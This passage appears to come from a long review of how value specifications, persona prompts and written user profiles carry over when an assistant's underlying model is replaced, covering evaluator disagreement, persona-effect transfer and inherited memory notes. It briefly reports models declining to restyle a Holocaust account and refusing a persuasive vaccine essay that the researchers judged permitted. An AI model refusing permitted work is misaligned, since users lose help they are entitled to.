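One of the disputed cases resembles Ruth's. A user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, so that friends would relate to it. The model declined and suggested sharing the story as it was. Gemini judged this compliant, citing a passage that allows the assistant to push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude judged it non-compliant, citing another passage in the same document that allows the assistant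 to transform material the user provides.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversight. They also found that no evaluator was always the strictest. Claude flagged the most responses overall, but it accepted an explanation of how banks assess loan risk that o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. An operator therefore could not correct for a change of evaluator by making the new one uniformly more lenient.

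Models would probably disagree less about ordinary requests than these agreement rates suggest, because the researchers built the scenarios to make values conflict. The rates also do not separate differences between evaluators from each evaluator's own inconsistency. That inconsistency was large in Clifford and colleagues' experiment, so it may account for part of the disagreement here.

### Why rankings can stay stable

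*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Its method ranks models by how well their behavior fits a constitution, here a list of criteria describing a value system such as kindness or conservatism. Models answer everyday questions without knowing the criteria. Other models then compare pairs of answers against the constitution, and a statistical procedure turns the comparisons into a score for each model. Judges that score well count for more, on the assumption that a kind model, for instance, is a better judge of kindness.

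To see whether wording mattered, the researchers had five models each write a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the American philosopher Russell Kirk. They then scored all five models under each version. The rankings did not depend strongly on the version, and no model gained an obvious advantage under the one it had written. The largest standard deviation in any model's score was 16 points, compared with a gap of 148 points between the best and worst of five models under a constitution for kindness.

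A ranking can be stable even when individual judgments are not, because it averages over many of them. Suppose two judges each prefer model X's answer to model Y's 60% of the time, independently and at random. On any single pair, the judges agree with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Yet after 1,000 comparisons each judge will almost certainly rank X above Y. EigenBench pools about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios in its main experiments. It also shows each judge a pair of answers in both orders and records a tie if the preference reverses, which removes one source of inconsistency before averaging.

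The wording test also changed the text and kept the same judges, whereas portability concerns keeping the text and changing the models. In a separate test that came closer to this, Chang and colleagues added two Claude models to a panel of four, with the new models answering questions as well as judging answers. Among the original four, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first and DeepSeek v3 last, but GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 changed places. In another experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku apply the same kindness constitution in the persona of each of 20 historical figures. The resulting judges ranged from secular to religious, with Richard Feynman and Lenin near the secular end and Pope Francis at the religious end.

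A stable ranking can help a company decide which model generally suits a set of values. It gives Ruth little protection, since she needs a decision about a single prescription, which an average can't provide.

People also interpret value words differently. When Chang and colleagues asked human judges to apply the kindness constitution, two people differed about as much as a person and a model did. Part of the variation therefore seems to come from the idea of kindness rather than from defects in the models. A public constitution may have no single correct reading to measure models against. Ruth's profile is different because she wrote it, or at least approved it, and can say what she meant.

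### Reducing the room for interpretation

Defenders of text can reply that all this counts against vague text, not against text as such. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues themselves recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of unusual cases. Ruth could replace her one-line principle with something like this:

> I make my own decisions, but I want to hear the main risk first. If I ask to stop a medicine, tell me once what could happen and then do as I say. My safety comes before my instructions only if I seem confused.

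This contains a definition, a worked case and a priority rule, and it makes B the correct reply. It also adds phrases that a model has to interpret, such as "the main risk" and "seem confused". But these are less open to interpretation than "autonomy" was, and a model that ignored the instruction about medicines would clearly be making a mistake.

Clifford and colleagues provide a partial test of this reply. Their refined procedure discards principles that seldom apply or often predict the wrong choice. It then gives a model cases where a borderline principle succeeded or failed and has the model write a more general and less ambiguous version. Many of the resulting principles contain exceptions, such as one that favors concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Agreement between models about which response a principle favored rose only from 72.2% to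 73.0%, well within the margin of error. Agreement about whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. The researchers suggest that the new principles were less ambiguous but more complex, and they attribute the fall largely to GPT-5.4-nano. Weak models may make more mistakes when a principle has extra conditions.

That counts against the idea that exceptions alone will make models agree. It does not fully test what the defenders have in mind, because the procedure selected principles by how well they predicted human choices and did not add worked cases or an order of priority. The Model Spec does include examples, and its evaluators still disagreed often, but Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did not compare it with a version that had none, so the examples may still have helped a great deal.

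One of their cases shows how a worked example can fail. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but the Model Spec contains an example in which the assistant writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. The researchers consider the two requests directly analogous, though one could object that a business plan is not a false claim about medicine. A worked example guides a model only if the model sees the new case as similar, and similarity is open to interpretation. The case is also imperfect evidence about profiles, because OpenAI trains its models to comply with the Model Spec, and this training may work differently from supplying the document with each request.

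Priority rules have better support, at least when software applies them. With the refined principles, the language model and the simple majority count agreed on 78.4% of choices, up from 73.4%, though the margins of error of about 4 points overlap. The count matched 64.6% of human choices, almost as many as the model's 65.5%. A rule that let the most accurate applicable principle decide did slightly worse, at 62.5%. An operator could therefore have the model answer a narrow question about each principle and leave the final decision to fixed code. This decision rule would carry over exactly to a new model, since the same answers would produce the same decision, but the answers would still depend on the model.

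All these remedies make a specification longer, which weakens one of the main reasons for using text. Radlinski and colleagues note that a longer summary can capture more of what a person wants but takes more effort to check. Ruth will probably read three sentences about her autonomy carefully, but she may not read three pages of definitions and exceptions as closely. She can also understand every word of the short version and still not know what her assistant will do. Choosing between the two replies about her prescription would take her less time than reading the three pages and would tell her more about the assistant than the one-line principle does.

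## Persona prompts moved to another model

Two models can agree about what a principle favors and still behave differently when told to play someone who holds it. A persona prompt such as Ruth's combines an age, an occupation and a priority, and a new model may respond to each in a different direction or with a different strength than the original model did. The evidence suggests that direction carries over better than strength.

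### Direction across twelve models

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a moral outlook and then had them take the Political Compass Test. The test's 62 propositions place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model took the test once endorsing a moral value and once rejecting it. The shift from the rejecting position to the endorsing one shows how the value affects that model's place on the two axes.

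To measure how closely the twelve arrows point in the same direction, the researchers scaled each arrow to length 1 and averaged them. The average has length 1 if all the arrows point the same way and a length near 0 if they cancel out. For twelve arrows pointing in random directions, this length would be about 0.26 on average and would exceed 0.5 about one time in twenty.

The study specified each value in more than one way. One version of the prompt contained a completed moral questionnaire, and the model had to treat the answers as its own. Another described the model as a person who strongly endorses or rejects the value.

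| Moral value | Agreement with a completed questionnaire | Agreement with a short description |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Utilitarianism (judging acts by their total benefit) | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Fairness | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Purity | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Care | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Deontology (judging acts by duties and rules) | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Most of these figures are well above chance. Deontology is the exception in both columns. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it leaves models more room for interpretation because it relies on many different rules rather than a single aim like total benefit. Endorsing authority moved nearly every model toward the authoritarian end, and endorsing care generally moved them left.

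The format of a persona prompt can matter as much as the value it describes. Models responded similarly to a utilitarianism questionnaire containing judgments about dilemmas from real history, but when they were told only to endorse utilitarianism, their responses shifted in directions about as varied as random ones. For authority and loyalty, the short description produced more agreement between models than the questionnaire did. Worked cases are therefore not always more portable than short descriptions. Which format is more portable may depend on how settled the meaning of the value's name is in the models' training text.

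The twelve models generally agreed, but there were exceptions. When asked to predict how a utilitarian would answer, Qwen2.5-7B moved toward the economic left, unlike the larger versions of the same model. If an operator switched to the smaller version to save money, the same prompt would shift answers on economic questions in the opposite direction.

The researchers also gave the same moral and political questions to 100 people, and compared 30 who mostly accepted the utilitarian choices with 30 who mostly did not. The utilitarians were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian. The models had moved in the same directions, but by 2.4 and 2.0 points. Some exaggeration on the economic axis is expected, because the models had to endorse every utilitarian item, while the people had to endorse only a majority. Still, different models can give similar portrayals of a persona that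 are all exaggerated.

### Persona effects, gains and Q²

Zhou and colleagues examine the strength of persona effects as well as their direction, and ask whether knowing how one model responds to a persona helps predict how another will. A persona effect is the change in the log odds of an answer when one attribute of the persona changes.

They measured each effect in the base model and in a further-trained checkpoint of it. A gain is the number by which the base effect is multiplied to get the trained effect. If training had only made the model more responsive to personas in general, one gain would fit every attribute. Separate gains are useful only if training consistently strengthened the effects of some attributes more than others.

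In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked whether to let an app read one's contacts. Changing "convenience before privacy" to "privacy before convenience" raises the log odds of refusing by 1.0 in the base version of the target model and by 2.0 in the trained version. Changing "retired accountant" to "retired nurse" raises them by 0.5 in both. The target's gains (the trained effect divided by the base effect) are 2.0 for privacy and 1.0 for occupation. The source model's gains are 1.0 for privacy and 2.0 for occupation.

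Suppose a researcher knows the target's base effects and wants to predict its trained ones. There are several ways to do it:

- Shared scaling multiplies both base effects by one number fitted to the target. The best number is 1.8.
- Adapted reuse borrows the source's gains and multiplies them all by one number fitted to the target, which Zhou and colleagues call an amplitude. The best amplitude is 1.25.
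- Refitting ignores the source and estimates each gain from the target's own data.

To score the predictions, the researchers use

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared actual effects).

A perfect prediction scores 1, a prediction that the persona changes nothing scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. A difference of 0.01 is one point.

| Method | Predicted privacy effect | Predicted occupation effect | Q² |
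|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effects | 2.0 | 0.5 | |
| Shared scaling | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Adapted reuse | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Refitting | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Borrowing the source model's pattern makes the result worse here because the pattern is wrong about which attribute matters more. Refitting looks impossible to beat only because the example uses the same effects for fitting and testing. The study uses different questions for each, so a method that fits chance variation in the fitting questions scores lower on the test questions.

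### Borrowing a pattern from another model

The study's 57 attributes range from age and occupation to risk tolerance and religious belief. Each prompt contained four worked examples, then a one-sentence persona, a situation and a choice between two answers. The study used 181 questions for fitting and 45 new ones for testing, covering three kinds of task: opinions, decisions and judgments of other people's behavior. Each attribute had a separate gain for each kind of task, so each pair of checkpoints had 171 gains. All seven pairs were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

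Testing whether a pattern transfers requires first establishing that the pattern exists. Separate gains predicted the new questions better than shared scaling in six of the seven pairs, but the advantage was statistically significant in only two, at 3.1 points for OLMo-3 and 1.3 for Qwen2.5. Even the larger advantage is modest, corresponding to a fall in OLMo-3's typical prediction error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds.

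Applying the gains from each of the seven pairs to the other six gives 42 transfers. With a single amplitude, the transferred gains predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of them, significantly so in 29. The median loss was about 1.9 points. No transfer was significantly better than shared scaling.

A variant called flexible reuse fits two numbers to the target. One sets the average level of the gains, and the other sets how closely to follow the source's differences between attributes, so the method can fall back on shared scaling if those differences don't help. Flexible reuse removed all the significant losses but produced no significant benefits. Its median improvement over shared scaling was 0.03 points.

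OLMo-3 provides the clearest test because it has the strongest pattern of its own. Refitting on OLMo-3 improved the result by 3.1 points. Using gains from the six other pairs worsened it by 1.8 points on average with one amplitude and improved it by 0.19 with two fitted numbers. Refitting was significantly better than using the gains from any of the six pairs. Most of the other targets had little pattern to predict, so a failure to transfer to them is less informative.

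Noise in the source gains explains little of the losses. When Zhou and colleagues added a comparable amount of noise to the target's own gains, this reproduced a median of only 8% of the gap in the 29 significant cases. The borrowed patterns beat the average of randomly shuffled versions in 34 of the 42 transfers, though significantly in only seven. The source therefore seems to contain some information about which attributes training strengthens, but too little to improve on a single multiplier.

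### What the target supplied

Each prediction in these transfers started from persona effects measured in the target model's own base version. Only the pattern of gains, meaning how training had changed the effects, came from the source model. An operator who moves Ruth's prompt between commercial models normally has no base version to measure.

In a separate test closer to the operator's situation, Zhou and colleagues predicted a target model's persona effects on the 45 new questions by multiplying another trained model's effects by a single number fitted to the target. The median Q² was 0.47, compared with 0.62 to 0.79 for scaling the target's own base effects. Fitting a separate multiplier for each attribute and task raised the typical score only to about 0.5. The best result with a single multiplier, 0.70, came from using Tülu to predict Llama-3.1, which was trained from the same base.

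A score of 0.47 means that another model's effects are informative, but the errors are still about 73% as large as the effects themselves. In OLMo-3, where the median score was 0.41, the typical error was about 1.3 in log odds, enough to turn an even chance of refusing into 79%. That is too coarse to predict how a new assistant will handle a particular request from Ruth. Refitted gains were also imprecise, with an error of 1.0 on effects with a typical size of 1.7.

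Even the direct test used some data from the target model, and the study's most useful control relates to this. When a method takes something from a source model and then adjusts it on the target, its success may come from the adjustment, which can be mistaken for transfer.

The invented example shows how misleading this can be. Flexible reuse would predict both of the target's gains exactly by subtracting each of the source's gains from 3, which gives 2.0 for privacy and 1.0 for occupation. The source's pattern is the reverse of the target's, and all the useful information came from the target. Two numbers cannot fit 171 gains as freely as they fit two, but the same mistake is possible on a smaller scale.

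The remedy is to compare the method with a baseline that uses the same target data but nothing from the source. In the study, shared scaling is that baseline, and the source appears to add almost nothing beyond it.

Zhou and colleagues applied similar reasoning to their own best method for changed prompts, which estimates new gains but penalizes departures from the old ones. In most settings, it did better than keeping the old pattern. But a version that pulled the estimates toward one common gain, with no information about the old pattern, did about equally well, so the benefit apparently came from restraining noisy estimates. A natural test of the claim that a persona "transfers" to a new model after a little tuning is to see how well the same tuning works without the old persona.

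### Rewording and the cases where reuse helped

The researchers also kept the model and changed the prompt. The original prompt had the model choose as the persona, while the new one gave it a third-person profile of a respondent and had it select that respondent's answer. With the new prompt, newly fitted gains predicted better than the old pattern scaled by a single amplitude in all six pairs tested.

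Looking at the gains would not have revealed the problem. When the worked examples changed along with the wording, the correlations between the old and new gains were 0.97 to 0.99 without subtracting their averages, but only 0.15 to 0.63 with the averages subtracted. A large common component can hide opposite differences. For instance, gains of 1.1 and 0.9 have an uncorrected correlation of 0.98 with gains of 0.9 and 1.1, although the stronger attribute is different in each pair.

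For an operator with one deployed model and no base version, a simpler comparison is more informative: Zhou and colleagues used the effects under the old wording, unchanged, to predict those under the new wording. Q² was between 0.69 and 0.81 in five models but 0.28 in Qwen3. Multiplying Qwen3's predicted effects by a single constant raised its Q² to 0.81, so rewording had mainly changed how strongly that model responded to personas in general.

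With one multiplier fitted in each case, effects from the old wording scored 0.70 to 0.82 across the six models, while effects from a different model had a median score of 0.47. This suggests that changing the model alters persona effects more than rewriting the prompt does. However, the comparison covers only one kind of rewriting, and a more drastic rewrite might alter the effects more.

The old pattern remained useful after some changes. When only the worked examples changed, gains learned from two earlier templates improved on shared scaling in four of the six pairs. In a separate set of 16 psychological and value attributes, gains learned with a persona from one country helped predict effects with a persona from another in all five models tested. The countries were the United States, Argentina, Germany, Australia and India, but all prompts were in English.

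Reuse also helped when data were scarce. With eight questions per attribute under a changed prompt, flexible reuse usually beat the penalized update. With 64 questions, it lost in all 12 settings, but measuring that many took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of checkpoints. An old measurement can therefore be a reasonable stopgap until there is enough data from the new setting, at least when the model hasn't changed.

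### Instability within one model

Any comparison of personas across models has to allow for how much results vary when the same test is repeated. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to models with 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, shuffling the questions into 250 different orders. They asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. For most experiments, they set the temperature to 0 to keep randomness low.

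Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. At that level, two runs with different question orders would typically differ by about 0.4 on the same question. An operator who estimated the variance between runs by sending an identical prompt twice at temperature 0 would miss almost all of this variation. Comparing an old and a new model on a persona questionnaire therefore requires testing each with several question orders, because otherwise the order could account for the apparent drift.

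Some methods expected to make models' answers more consistent made them more variable. Asking models to reason before answering generally had this effect, apparently because they produced different justifications on different runs. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made the largest models' answers less variable but smaller models' answers more variable. A Buddhist monk persona gave less variable answers than the default assistant, and a persona with schizophrenia gave more variable ones, so a noise estimate made with one persona may be wrong for another. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports on a questionnaire may not match what a model does elsewhere.

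Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) studied other tasks in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*. They gave five models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics and had them complete surveys, write essays and social media posts, and hold conversations. Another model judged which traits the writing showed. The consistency score runs from 0, when every response shows the same trait, to 1, when the traits are spread evenly.

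Assigned moods scored between 0.00 and 0.26 depending on the model, and assigned political views between 0.36 and 0.70. The best and worst political scores both came from Llama models. A 93-to-7 split between two traits scores about 0.36 and an 81-to-19 split about 0.70, so the same political persona can be fairly steady in one model and often absent in another.

Structured tasks produced the most consistent personas. In conversation, assigned traits were not significantly more consistent than traits the researchers had never mentioned. This is understandable, since a question about favorite music gives a libertarian persona little occasion to express libertarian views. But the difference makes a survey a poor test of a persona intended for conversation.

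Reusens and colleagues also found that models fill in traits that a persona leaves out. Unless told otherwise, the models tended to be happy, agreeable and conscientious. Other traits came from stereotypes. For example, the models portrayed an economist as more introverted than people in other jobs. Ruth's prompt does not mention her temperament or her politics, so each model has to fill them in. The researchers warn that these defaults and stereotypes differ between models. Two models could therefore apply every word of her prompt in the same way and still portray noticeably different women.

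### Longer prompts and larger models

Zhou and colleagues used single-sentence personas in their main experiments. To test a trait's effect within a longer description, they inserted or replaced one trait in detailed synthetic profiles, the longest of which made a prompt of nearly 4,000 tokens (the small pieces into which models divide text). In the base models, the trait kept only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone.

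At 2 to 10% of its strength, the invented privacy statement that raised the chance of refusal from 50% to 88% would raise it only to between 51 and 55%. Many other lines in the full profile also influence the answer, so the weakening does not make the profile a worse description, but results for one-sentence personas cannot simply be carried over to long ones. These small effects are also hard to measure. In the base version of Qwen2.5, switching to a less precise number format changed the results by more than the effects themselves.

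Combinations of attributes further complicate portability. The researchers paired a country, the United States or India, with a preference such as a liking for risk, and compared the country's influence when the preference was relevant to the question and when it was not. When the preference was relevant, training reduced the country's relative influence in Tülu, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 but increased it in Qwen3.5. If a prompt mentions both Ruth's nationality and her concern for privacy, their relative influence could therefore differ between these models, even within the Qwen line.

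The main transfer result is fairly robust within its own setting. Adapted reuse still did worse than shared scaling in most transfers when the trained models received the prompts as chat messages, when the two answers were swapped, and when a separate writer supplied new test questions. But all these checks required a choice between A and B, and the researchers read the answer from next-token probabilities. A model can favor one answer in those probabilities and write something else when it is free to answer at length. Gains also cannot represent an effect that training creates from nothing, because they only multiply existing effects.

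Persona effects may carry over better between larger models. Tosato and colleagues' finding that larger models answer more consistently gives some reason to expect this, but a model can answer consistently and still differ from its predecessor. Zhou and colleagues' result is good evidence against assuming that persona effects carry over. Because they tested no model above 9 billion parameters, it is much weaker evidence about how badly the effects carry over between the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

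### Responsive models and human answers

An operator who chooses a new model version because it reacts more strongly to personas may get one that matches human answers less closely. Zhou and colleagues tested this way of choosing against American survey data. From each of eight model lines, they picked one checkpoint for its responsiveness to personas and one for its closeness to human answers on a set of development questions. On other questions, the checkpoint picked for responsiveness matched the human answers less closely than the other in six of the eight lines.

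They measured fit with a loss that is highest for confident mistakes. Giving each answer to a two-answer question a 50% chance produces a loss of 0.69. Across eleven survey dimensions, choosing the more responsive version of Qwen2.5 added 1.41 to the loss. Overconfidence can easily produce figures this large. If 60% of a group would say yes and the model gives yes a probability of 99%, its loss on that question is 1.85, even though it picked the more popular answer.

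In every comparison, the more responsive checkpoint was the trained one, so these comparisons cannot separate responsiveness from other effects of training. But overconfidence seems to explain most of the penalty for choosing the more responsive checkpoint. After the researchers fitted one number per checkpoint to human answers, making its probabilities more or less extreme, the penalty fell to at most 0.005.

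This correction cannot fix a persona that shifts a model's answers in the wrong direction. If a model predicts that older people favor a policy more than younger people when the reverse is true, making its answers less extreme still leaves the two groups in the wrong order. On a set of 72 survey questions, the corrected models covered only 12 to 29% of the distance from a 50/50 guess to the real distribution of answers.

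The correction also has to be refitted when the model changes. A correction fitted on some survey waves worked almost equally well on another, but using the base version's correction for the trained version added about 0.04 to the loss in both Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. In a related test with correctly adjusted models, telling the model which group the respondent belonged to reduced the loss by only 0.015 in Qwen2.5 and 0.006 in Llama-3.1. An outdated correction could therefore increase the loss by more than the persona prompt reduces it.

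## User profiles and memory notes written in words

Researchers wrote the persona prompts in these experiments, but a model may have written the description of Ruth that her assistant relies on, based on what she said and did over months of use. When the operator replaces that model, the new model has to act on text it did not write, about events it may have no other record of.

### From a history to a decision

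Suppose that over a year Ruth refuses to let four apps read her contacts, deletes her location history, and readily sends her blood test results to her clinic. A writer model summarizes this history in one sentence: "Ruth values her privacy and dislikes sharing personal data." Months later, her new cardiologist requests a list of her medicines, and a reader model given that sentence refuses the request.

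The writer caused the error by leaving the clinic out of the sentence, and no reader could recover it. A later step could also have caused the same refusal. If the store holds hundreds of notes, search software selects a few for each request and may miss the one about clinics. The reader may also misapply the right note. When an operator changes the model, a new reader takes over at once, but the stored notes still lack whatever the old writer left out.

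### A reader trained on profiles

Sorensen and colleagues used an encoder to write value profiles and a decoder to read them, with no search. To measure how much information a description contains about a person, they compared the decoder's prediction error with that of a decoder given no information about the person. If a person's raw ratings reduce the error by 0.10 and a profile written from them reduces it by 0.07, the profile has kept 70% of the usable information.

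Raw ratings helped the decoder most, followed by profiles and then demographics. But profiles had no advantage over demographics in a survey of American political opinion, where the demographic facts included political affiliation. Profiles and demographics together generally predicted best, so Ruth's age and former job are worth keeping even in a profile that describes her values well.

The results also depended on which model wrote the profiles. Profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions on all four large datasets. Profiles by two smaller Gemma 2 models improved them on three but gave no significant benefit on the fourth, which concerned toxic language in conversations. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that when several values fit the same ratings, the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Ruth's refusals, for example, would fit either a dislike of apps or a concern for privacy.

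The figure of over 70% also depends on which model reads the profile, so it must be measured again for any other model. The decoder was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that the researchers had fine-tuned to predict ratings from such profiles. A general assistant given Ruth's profile has had no such training and might extract less from it, or more if it is much more capable.

There is some reason to think that readers other than this decoder could use the profiles. The researchers did not train the encoder, so training could not have led it to use wording that only this decoder could interpret. They also showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of the decoder's predictions and asked it to match them. It did so correctly 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. But they had chosen pairs of profiles with very different predictions. It is much easier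 to tell a believer in individual liberty from someone who puts the collective good first, on a question about refusing a vaccine, than to predict one person's ratings.

Accurate prediction may also require little information about the individual. On the political survey and the toxicity data, giving each person one of eight shared profiles predicted about as well as giving everyone their own. A new reader could do well on such a test while ignoring whatever distinguishes Ruth from the others in her group.

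### Profiles tuned to one recommender

Training the writer to suit a particular reader could make its profiles more useful to that reader and less useful to any other. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested such a method, LangPTune, in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*. A language model wrote a profile from four films or books a person had reviewed, and a recommender used the profile to rank thousands of others. The writer received a higher reward when the recommender ranked the person's next choice near the top. A penalty for departing too far from its earlier writing was meant to keep the profiles readable. The researchers alternated between training the writer and training the recommender.

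With Llama 3 as the writer, the ranking score for films, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.023 to 0.049. Training only the writer gave 0.038, and training only the recommender gave 0.046, so most of the improvement for films was possible without changing how the model wrote. For books, training the writer helped more than training the recommender.

To check that the tuned profiles still made sense to other readers, the researchers asked GPT-4 and human volunteers recruited online to use them to pick which of two films a person watched next. Tuning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73.3% to 76.7%, or 15 more correct choices out of 450. Human accuracy rose from 54.7% to 58.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Profiles tuned for one reader therefore remained usable by others, and the tuning may have helped them slightly. The recommender's ranking score can't be compared directly with accuracy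 on a two-way choice, so these results don't show how much of the gain carried over.

GPT-4 did almost as well, at 75.6%, with the raw details of the four films, which were nearly twice as long as the tuned profile. The recommender scored 9% lower with profiles of up to 512 tokens, and 41% lower with profiles of up to 64, than a trained recommender that received the raw details. This result suggests that a very short profile of Ruth, though it may be easy to check and move, will leave out much of what a reader could have used.

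### Edits that changed every rating alike

A model can predict well from a profile without using the profile's content. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) repeats and extends a 2024 study by Jerome Ramos and colleagues, in which one language model summarized people's reviews and a second was fine-tuned to predict their star ratings from the summaries. Predictions from the summaries were nearly as accurate as predictions from the reviews. With film descriptions included, the average error was 0.78 stars with a summary and 0.76 with the reviews.

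Mamie and van den Bergh then edited a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies to describe a fan of crime and mystery thrillers instead. They had the model rate 330 films, divided equally between romance, action and crime. The edit raised predicted ratings by 0.09 stars for crime films and 0.06 for romance films, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order of the films hardly changed. The researchers also altered the model's activations to shift its internal representation of the person from romance to crime, but the rankings still did not change.

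The profile accounted for nearly half of the variation in the predictions, but it mostly raised or lowered the person's predicted ratings for all films. Particular combinations of profile and film accounted for only 4% of the variation when the model saw titles alone, and 16% when it also saw descriptions.

The researchers attribute this to how the reader was trained. It had learned to predict ratings of films that people had already chosen to watch, so it never saw a person paired with a film they would have avoided. To predict those ratings, it only needed to know who rates generously and which films are popular with their viewers. When the researchers asked it to pick a film a person had watched from among 99 others, it did little or no better than chance. An older method trained on ranking, which uses no written profiles, did much better on the same films, so the data contained enough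 information to do better.

This limits Radlinski and colleagues' claim that people could steer recommendations by editing a summary of their tastes, because the effect of an edit depends on the model that reads it. If Ruth adds that her clinicians may see her medical details, one model might share more with clinicians, while another might become slightly more willing to share with everyone. Both models' answers would change, so a test that counted only how many changed could not distinguish the two models.

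### Finding the relevant line

A stored profile also tends to contain much that is irrelevant to the decision at hand. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six reward models find and follow the relevant parts. Reward models judge which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use them to train other models. Four of the six were general language models acting as judges, and two were trained specifically to score responses.

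Each profile contained about 200 statements of values, based on a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, and four style preferences, such as warm or concise replies. The researchers combined 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences and built 165,888 comparisons. In each, the model had to choose the response that suited the person.

The best model chose correctly 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% with the full one. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. This gap of about 25 points probably overstates the effect of the irrelevant statements, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from the relevant statements. GPT-4.1 is stronger than the smaller version among the six models, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between the models.

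When one response matched only the user's values and the other matched only the user's preferred style, and the prompt gave no priority, all six models favored style. On average, they chose the response with the preferred style roughly two times out of three, about 33 percentage points more often than the other. The preference for style remained strong when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so it was not just because the values were hard to find among 200 statements. If Ruth likes warm replies, such a model might choose a friendly message that encourages her to share her contacts over a curt one that protects them.

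The models differed in ways that matter when one replaces another. Information about values helped the general language models more than information about style, while the specialized scoring models did better on style. Asking for reasoning before a choice improved GPT-4.1-Mini by 5 to 6 points when it had to follow values, but did not improve Llama 3.1. Without a profile, all the models favored secular responses, and with one they were 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular people than for traditional ones. The same profile could therefore serve Ruth less well after a change of model, and an instruction that helped the old model find the relevant line might not help the new one.

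The test is artificial because GPT-4o wrote the responses and each comparison had one correct answer by design. A real person might well prefer a kind reply to one that matches her survey answers. None of the six models is among the leading systems of late 2026, which may be better at picking out what is relevant.

### Notes inherited from another model

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had models take over notes that a different model had written for its own use, which none of the experiments above did. To control the conditions, they generated 48 synthetic histories, each with 160 questions on topics such as facts, changes over time and contradictions. Names and values were random codes, so a model could not know the answers from its training and had almost no chance of guessing them.

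Two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, served as writers and readers. The researchers compared four ways of storing a history:

- A full transcript, which the reader goes through for every question.
- Passages of the transcript, from which search software retrieves eight for each question.
- Notes, in which the writer summarizes the history in its own words, up to a size limit.
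- A fixed schema, in which the writer fills in records such as "project A, deadline, Friday". The researchers decided in advance which relations the records could contain.

The first two don't need a writer, so changing the writer cannot affect them. For the others, each model read both its own store and the other model's.

| Store | Accuracy with Llama as reader | Accuracy with Qwen as reader |
|---|---|---|
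| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed schema filled in by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed schema filled in by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Retrieved passages | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Full transcript | 71.2% | 91.1% |

To express what survives a change of model, Goyal and Ray use

retained performance = (accuracy with the inherited store − chance) / (accuracy with the reader's own store − chance).

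If an operator replaces Llama with Qwen and keeps Llama's notes, Qwen scores 0.339, compared with 0.472 on its own notes, a loss of 13.28 percentage points. Because chance performance is effectively zero here, retained performance is 0.339 / 0.472, or 0.72. In the other direction, Llama scores 0.475 with Qwen's notes and 0.376 with its own, so it gains 9.91 points and retained performance is 1.26. With the fixed schema, the changes were −0.11 and +0.02 points.

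The formula compares the new model's score with the score it would have reached using its own notes, but an operator may care more about how it compares with the old model. Llama answered 37.6% of the questions from its notes. After the upgrade, Qwen answers 33.9% from the same notes, even though it scores 20 points higher than Llama on full transcripts.

### An average that describes neither direction

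Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray committed to four tests, each requiring an effect of more than 5 points. One predicted that notes would lose retained performance when the writer changed, averaged over both directions. That prediction failed, with an estimated gain of 1.47 points. A second prediction, that notes would lose more than the fixed schema, also failed.

Notes do not always move safely between models. Replacing Llama with Qwen causes a large loss, and the average is close to zero only because a large gain in the opposite direction cancels it.

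The average is still useful for a narrower question, whether a model reads its own notes better than another model's. Both directions involve the same two writers, so averaging them cancels the difference in the quality of their writing. The models scored 42.4% on average with their own notes and 40.7% with each other's, a difference of 1.7 points. By contrast, changing the writer from Llama to Qwen raised accuracy by about 10 points for one reader and 13 for the other. This suggests that Qwen scored lower with Llama's notes mainly because they left too much out, not because of their style. In a preliminary check with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 64.5%, though Llama's took up more space.

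This gives operators reason to expect the unfavorable direction. People usually upgrade to a better model, and if that model also writes better notes, the notes it inherits will be worse than those it would have written. The study tested only two models, both small by current standards, so it cannot show how common this is.

### A search index converted halfway

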